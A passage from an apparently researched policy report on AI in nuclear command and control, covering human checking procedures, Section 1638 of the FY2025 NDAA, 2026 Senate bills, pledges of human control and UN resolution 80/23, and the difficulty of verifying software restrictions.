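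The difference can be large. Suppose that a person working alone judges 80 percent of cases correctly, and that someone allowed to change their answer does so 46 percent of the time when advice contradicts it, whether the advice is right or wrong. Suppose also that two people make mistakes independently and either can object.

| Procedure | Machine's errors caught | Machine's correct answers disputed |
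|---|---|---|
| One person, who may switch | 43% | 11% |
| One person, whose first answer stands | 80% | 20% |
| Two people, who may both switch | 68% | 20% |
| Two people, whose first answers stand | 96% | 36% |

On these illustrative numbers, one person whose first answer is final catches more errors than two people who can both change their answers, without disputing more of the machine's correct answers. Fixing a poor procedure is therefore more useful than adding a second person to it. But catching nearly every error means disputing more than a third of the machine's correct answers, and each dispute takes time to resolve. Planners who prepare targets in peacetime have time for this, but a missile crew under attack probably doesn't.

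The drawback would be much smaller for a drafted launch message, because a trained officer copying one choice from a list should be right far more than 80 percent of the time. The officer who hears the president's decision could write it down before the software displays its draft. A fixed rule would then compare the two versions, and if they differed, the officer would ask the president to repeat the choice. If they matched, the check would add only seconds.

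Nobody can do the same for a search through thousands of satellite images, since the software is used because people can't search them all. Supervisors could instead give a second analyst a sample that mixes images the program flagged with images it passed over, without saying which are which. The analyst's answers would reveal launchers the program missed as well as objects it wrongly identified as launchers. But a sample only estimates how often the program fails, and it may not include the particular error that matters.

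Two people can also work from different information, with one seeing the program's conclusion and the other seeing only the original sensor data. This would preserve the kind of comparison that showed that the 1980 alerts were false.

The machine must also be independent of its users. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Cold War Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their existing fears, so its output could look like independent confirmation while largely repeating what they already believed. VRYAN contributed to a Soviet nuclear scare in 1983.

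Supervisors could keep checkers alert by planting occasional false answers in the software's output and counting how many the checkers catch. In the order path, supervisors should do this only in simulators. The false alerts of 1980 and 2018 both involved test material that resembled a real warning, and a deliberately wrong launch message on a working network could cause the accident the test was meant to prevent.

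All these procedures assume that people can still do the task without the machine. An officer who has used software for every message or image for several years may be unable to give a reliable first answer. Crews would need regular practice with the software switched off, and commanders would need to accept that some of the crews' scores would be lower.

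## Section 1638 and the international pledges of human control

Commanders can order crews to practise without software, or to give their own answer before seeing the software's, but a later commander can drop either rule. Governments have also made broader commitments about AI and nuclear weapons. The main American law is Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, enacted on 23 December 2024. Four nuclear powers have promised to keep the decision to launch under human control, and in December 2025 the UN General Assembly called for human control over the whole command system. These texts are mostly consistent on the decision to launch but differ on how far software may handle the order afterwards.

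### The wording of Section 1638

AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in an online collection of AI laws, reproduces the section. It opens with a "sense of Congress", a formal statement of opinion. Congress sees opportunities to use AI to secure strategic communications and early-warning networks, to plan more efficiently and so reduce unintended damage, and to model how weapons work. It also asks for "particular care" that these tools do not make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise. Congress was therefore not trying to keep AI out of the networks that carry launch orders.

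Congress then states as policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" and lists three ways it might.

Section 1638 refers to "the functionality of weapons systems", a phrase Congress did not explain. A natural reading is that adding AI to a missile or bomber should not weaken devices such as the permissive action link, the coded lock on most weapons.

Another is through "the validation of communications from command authorities", the crew's check that an order is genuine. Software that accepted a forged order would compromise this check, and software that held back a genuine one arguably would too. But Congress did not ban AI from this step, and a detector that only raises an alarm about a message after the code check appears to be allowed.

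The last concerns the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". A positive action is something a person does, so if software would launch unless an officer pressed a stop button, leaving the button alone would not count. The automated response that Lowther and McGiffin proposed would also break the principle, even though a president would have approved its rules beforehand. Congress did not specify how many people must act or at which steps, and did not mention the two-person rule.

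A drafting error could produce a valid message that orders the wrong attack and still passes all three tests. The crew would then carry out an attack that the president had not chosen, even though every safeguard that Congress named was intact.

### What a policy statement binds

A sense of Congress has no legal force. The policy statement is somewhat stronger because it declares the policy of the United States, not only the opinion of Congress. But it uses "should" where a binding rule would normally use "shall", and it assigns no official a task, deadline or report. It does not define AI, create a penalty or withhold money. A court would probably find little in it to enforce.

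Congress did not make spending on AI in nuclear command conditional, though it has written stronger rules of this kind elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a provision of the FY2026 act that limits spending on a joint command-and-control project until the secretary of defense supplies a framework for guiding investment and measuring progress.

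The statement still has some use. Officials who certify nuclear equipment can cite it in their requirements, and members of Congress can ask a commander how a new program complies with it. It also remains in force when the president changes, because only Congress can repeal it.

Some supporters claimed that section 1638 does more than its text supports. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, published by Encode, a campaign group that says it helped develop the section, says the section ensures that final authorisation stays under human control. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* says it directs that nuclear weapons remain under "meaningful human control". The section does not contain that phrase, and its statement that AI "should not" compromise a safeguard cannot ensure that the safeguard is kept.

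None of the provisions that the Congressional Research Service selected from the fiscal 2026 act deals with nuclear command or amends Section 1638, but a few general ones could still affect nuclear command. Congress told the Pentagon to write a security policy for all its AI systems, covering risks such as poisoned training data, and to set up a team to develop standards for testing AI models and measuring their performance.

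### Orders and bills in 2026

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), President Trump's main order on military AI, does not mention nuclear weapons in its public text. The presidential memorandum, dated 5 June, tells agencies to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers. It requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it stresses the chain of command. A classified annex was due within 90 days.

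Trump also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden had issued in October 2024, and its associated guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions. The rescission left Section 1638 in place but removed a more direct prohibition. The annex may have restored that prohibition in secret.

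*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that earlier in the year Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered a policy requiring companies to accept "any lawful use" of the AI models they sell to the Pentagon. Under such a contract, a company could not keep its model out of nuclear targeting or message drafting unless the law prohibited those uses. The exact wording of the law therefore matters more than it did when suppliers could set their own limits.

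Several senators proposed firmer wording. In March 2026, Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would forbid the Pentagon from using AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". The secretary of defense could waive the bill's limits on autonomous weapons but not its nuclear prohibition. In a one-page summary, *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), the Office of Senator Slotkin argues that some command decisions are too consequential for machines, whatever the merits of AI in making them.

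Kirsten Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), followed in June. It would forbid AI in the execution of a launch and in "the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon". A critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft called it misleading to suggest that the bill would "prohibit" the military's use of AI. That criticism is fair for the part on autonomous weapons, which allows several exceptions, but the nuclear clause is much closer to a flat ban.

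According to Liang, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation act, which the committee finished on 10 June, would instead prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a rule in 2023. The committee left out Gillibrand's ban on targeting.

A law meant to keep people in charge of both the "decision" to attack and its "execution" has to name each step, because a ban that names only one might not cover the other. If a president orders an attack and software then fires the missiles without a crew, the committee's ban might not apply, because a person made the decision, but Slotkin's and Gillibrand's would. If software decides to attack and a crew carries out its order, the committee's ban would apply, but Slotkin's might not.

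By mid-November 2026, none of these bans had become law. The House narrowly passed a less specific version of the defence bill in July, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version that month in protest at the war with Iran. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) notes that Congress returned after the elections with very little time to negotiate and pass a joint text.

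Even if Congress enacted a ban on AI in nuclear launch, the administration might not follow it. War on the Rocks reports that the administration has responded to some requirements in the fiscal 2026 act by denying that Congress can limit its power, or by refusing to comply. The ban might then depend on whether Congress was willing to cut off funding to enforce it.

### What the nuclear powers have promised

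The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy made the broadest American promise, which was to keep a person in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear use. According to ChinaTalk, the sentence appears in a paragraph on unintended escalation, and the drafters wanted to address AI because outside experts had begun to debate it.

Because the review's promise includes the word "informing," it covers warning and perhaps targeting, which come before the president's decision. But it applies only to "critical" actions, and the government decides which actions those are. It could count the crew's launch as critical but not the choice of a radio link. AI can also take part in an action that keeps a human in the loop, as long as a person has to act before the next step. A later president can replace the review without asking Congress because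 it is an administration's policy.

Britain and France use nearly the same wording. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the text of resolution 80/23, quotes their long-standing policy of maintaining "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing their decisions. "Involvement" may be weaker than "control", since someone who only watches a screen is involved, but the two governments promised both.

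China's commitment is narrower. On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement does not cover how that decision is prepared or carried out. John Shanahan, writing for the Arms Control Association in 2025, described the agreement as evidence of a consensus that AI must never supplant human judgment in "the authorization or execution" of a launch. That aim is sensible, but it goes further than what the two leaders agreed.

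The narrow wording could also allow a system like the one Lowther and McGiffin proposed. A government could argue that a person kept control of the decision by approving the rules in advance, and that software merely applied them. Another government would probably reject that argument, but the statement does not settle the dispute.

### The General Assembly's resolution

The UN General Assembly went further than the Biden–Xi statement, though in a non-binding resolution. It demanded "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to report voluntarily on how they carry out those policies.

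Members adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained, so no country with nuclear weapons voted in favour.

Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report the reasons several governments gave. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves before the General Assembly took it up. Britain, France and the United States objected that the text ignored the potential benefits of AI for NC3, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan argued that the resolution missed risks outside NC3 and overlooked how much nuclear states differ in how they run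 these systems and what they disclose about them.

The objection about benefits is accurate, because the resolution mentions that AI might help verify disarmament but not that it might protect a communication link from attack. The American vote may also reflect a wider dislike of international rules on AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation warning that a companion resolution on military AI could lead to "a global governance regime" for the technology.

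Three of the opponents had already made their own pledges of human control, so their votes are poor evidence that they plan to automate a launch. Russia's position is harder to judge. The resolution's preamble notes pledges by the United States, China, Britain and France, but none by Russia. Perimeter, at least in the form that entered service, kept people at the reserve command post, so Russia could probably have made a similar pledge without changing its system. Russia may prefer to keep its adversaries uncertain, or to deal with the other nuclear powers directly.

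The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* calls the resolution a cautious step towards reducing risk, still limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. The resolution's most practical effect may be procedural, because members put the subject on the agenda of the session that opened in September 2026.

### Which steps the texts cover

In the table below, "arguable" means that the text's general wording could cover a step it does not name. The last three rows are bills, and the table covers only their nuclear provisions.

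| Text | Decision to launch | Drafting and routing the order | Validating the order | Targeting | Crew's act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | Yes | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Yes |
| British and French policy | Yes | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Yes |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Assumed, not stated | No | Yes | No | Yes |
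| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Yes | In general terms | In general terms | Arguable | In general terms |
| Slotkin bill, 2026 | Arguable | No | No | No | Yes |
| Gillibrand bill, 2026 | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| Senate committee draft, 2026 | Yes | No | No | No | Arguable |

Only Section 1638 mentions validating an order, and none of the eight texts mentions drafting or routing one. Governments are most likely to try AI first in these jobs, since few officials propose letting software decide on a nuclear attack.

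Whether the UN resolution covers targeting depends on how broadly "command, control and communications" is defined. Mennesson and Harjani include planning among the functions of NC3, which would bring in target lists and strike options. A government that defined NC3 as only the communication links could exclude them.

### The case for a simple pledge

Supporters of a short pledge can point out that in 2024 the United States and China, which agree on little else about nuclear weapons, accepted a statement about the decision to launch. When the General Assembly voted on a longer text a year later, China abstained and the United States voted against it. If negotiators had insisted in 2024 on covering every step of the order path, they might have reached no agreement.

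A pledge can also discourage automation even without inspectors to verify it. A government that wants to frighten an opponent with an automatic launch system has to tell the opponent that the system exists. If that government had pledged human control, it would be announcing that it had broken its pledge. The surveys by Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that leaders might be tempted to make such threats, so making them more politically damaging has some value.

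This argument does not apply to software that nobody wants to advertise. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, is more worried about AI that speeds up the work behind a decision. In the association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), he warns that speed may endanger human oversight of both key decisions and "the plans that support them". He quotes the commander of STRATCOM, who wrote in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data.

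Under the Biden–Xi statement, a president who picks one of three options has controlled the decision, even if software ranked the targets behind those options. A stricter pledge would have to specify what people must check before the options reach the president, and the governments have not agreed on that even in outline.

Mennesson and Harjani identify the same gap in the UN resolution. Its supporters have yet to define human control, decide what qualifies as oversight, or work out how to hold anyone accountable in such a secretive field. This weakens the resolution as a standard but may have helped it pass, since 118 governments did not have to agree on these points.

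### Whether anyone could check

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) proposes five principles for using AI in the nuclear enterprise, including keeping meaningful human control and recognising how hard international verification would be. Traditional arms control mostly counted large objects. Satellites can photograph silos and bombers, and inspectors can count the warheads on a missile. But a program that launches missiles by itself may look exactly like one that waits for a person's order, and both could run on the same computer.

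Inspecting a sample of sites works much less well for software. Suppose a country has 50 sites with launch equipment and inspectors visit five at random. If half the sites ran a banned program, the chance of missing it would be about 2.5 percent. If only one site ran it, the chance would be 90 percent, and one site might be enough if it could send orders to the rest. The host could also remove the program before the visit and reinstall it afterwards.

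A government could instead give inspectors a digital fingerprint of its software, a short number produced from the whole program by a standard calculation. Changing a single character of the program would almost certainly change the number, so inspectors could return later and confirm that the file was the same. But they could not learn from the fingerprint what the program does or whether the launch computers run that file. To learn that, they would need to study the code and the machines, and they would then also learn how to attack the system.

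A physical step would be easier to inspect. If no missile can leave its silo until two people turn switches that complete an electrical circuit, visitors could trace the circuit without reading any code. Such an inspection would be better suited to checking the "positive human actions" in Section 1638 than a promise about decisions, because inspectors cannot see a person's judgment. But the visit would not rule out another way of sending the missile a launch command. The Soviet command rockets could reportedly send launch commands straight to the silos, and an inspector who watched a crew at its console would have learned nothing about them.

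The political conditions for inspections are also poor. Kimball notes that New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in early 2026. Negotiators would therefore have to create new inspection arrangements for software that both militaries guard more closely than their missiles.

### Turning the principle into procedures

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. The most detailed public attempt is a national one, in Gillibrand's bill. Before the Pentagon used a "high-consequence" AI application in operations, an official at the level of under secretary or vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, or higher, would have to certify in writing that it met a list of conditions:

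- realistic testing, including against an adversary where feasible
- a record of the program's known limits and the ways it can fail
- clear procedures for operators to override the program or switch it off
- a fallback for when it fails or someone compromises it
- logs good enough for a later investigation
- continuous monitoring after it enters service

The Pentagon would also have to identify an accountable person, or chain of people, with the "practical ability" to stop the program. It would normally notify the armed services committees at least 15 days before first using a new category of application, but in extraordinary circumstances could notify them up to 48 hours afterwards.

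These conditions are much closer to a working procedure than any of the international pledges, but it is unclear whether they would cover the handling of orders. Gillibrand's definition of "high-consequence" mentions any use relating to NC3. Her list of categories that the secretary must designate ranges from cyber operations to autonomous weapons, but its only nuclear entry is for targeting and launch, which another section of the bill bans outright. The conditions might therefore not apply to software that drafts, routes or validates an order unless the secretary chose to add it. Naming those three tasks in the list would ensure that the conditions cover them.

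The requirement for an accountable person has limits too. The bill would give that person access to the basis for the program's important outputs only "to the extent technically feasible", and for a large neural network that access may be very limited. The experiments on human checking also suggest that a named official who sees the program's answer first may adopt it. Having the official form an answer before seeing the program's is more likely to prevent an error than accountability, which helps investigators know whom to question afterward.

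An officer with an override for a faulty routing program could also switch off a sound one during an attack, by mistake or because an enemy has fed the officer false information. The danger is small if the order then goes out over every link by fixed rules, as it can today. It would grow if the military retired that method and came to depend on the program, so keeping the method matters as much as having the override.

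The Senate committee's draft has some overlapping requirements for autonomous weapons and military AI in general. According to Liang, they include human supervision, fail-safe controls, records of how a system selected its targets, and a central store of reports on failures and near misses. Such a store would have helped NORAD, which had kept no records of false data from faulty equipment before June 1980. The committee also wants the Pentagon to assess whether using AI erodes essential military skills. But the draft relies on a Pentagon office for testing, and the administration proposed to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

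The ban on AI in nuclear targeting is the most contested of these safeguards. Congress took a different view in Section 1638, where it welcomed AI that makes planning more efficient and reduces unintended damage. A planner could argue that software that finds a smaller weapon or a safer aim point saves lives, and that banning it would make a strike more destructive. Supporters of the ban can reply that planners managed without machine learning for decades, and that a false target in an authentic order is almost impossible to catch later.

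How many useful tools the ban would rule out depends on how it defines AI. Gillibrand and Slotkin both use an existing legal definition that covers machine-based systems which make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. On a broad reading, this could include the ordinary optimisation programs that match weapons to targets. Mennesson and Harjani use the term only for systems trained on large amounts of data, which would exclude those programs. A ban on learned software that nominates targets, with an explicit exception for fixed-rule calculations, would address the main danger and rule out fewer useful tools.

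Saltini proposed in 2023 that the nuclear powers quickly agree to a moratorium on integrating high-risk AI models into nuclear command, while experts held unofficial talks on practical ways to assure human oversight. The moratorium would face the full verification problem, and governments would first have to agree on which models are high-risk. The talks would require less of governments, because American and Chinese specialists could compare how each side might stop a drafting error or test a crew's independence without disclosing a code, a circuit or the location of a command post.
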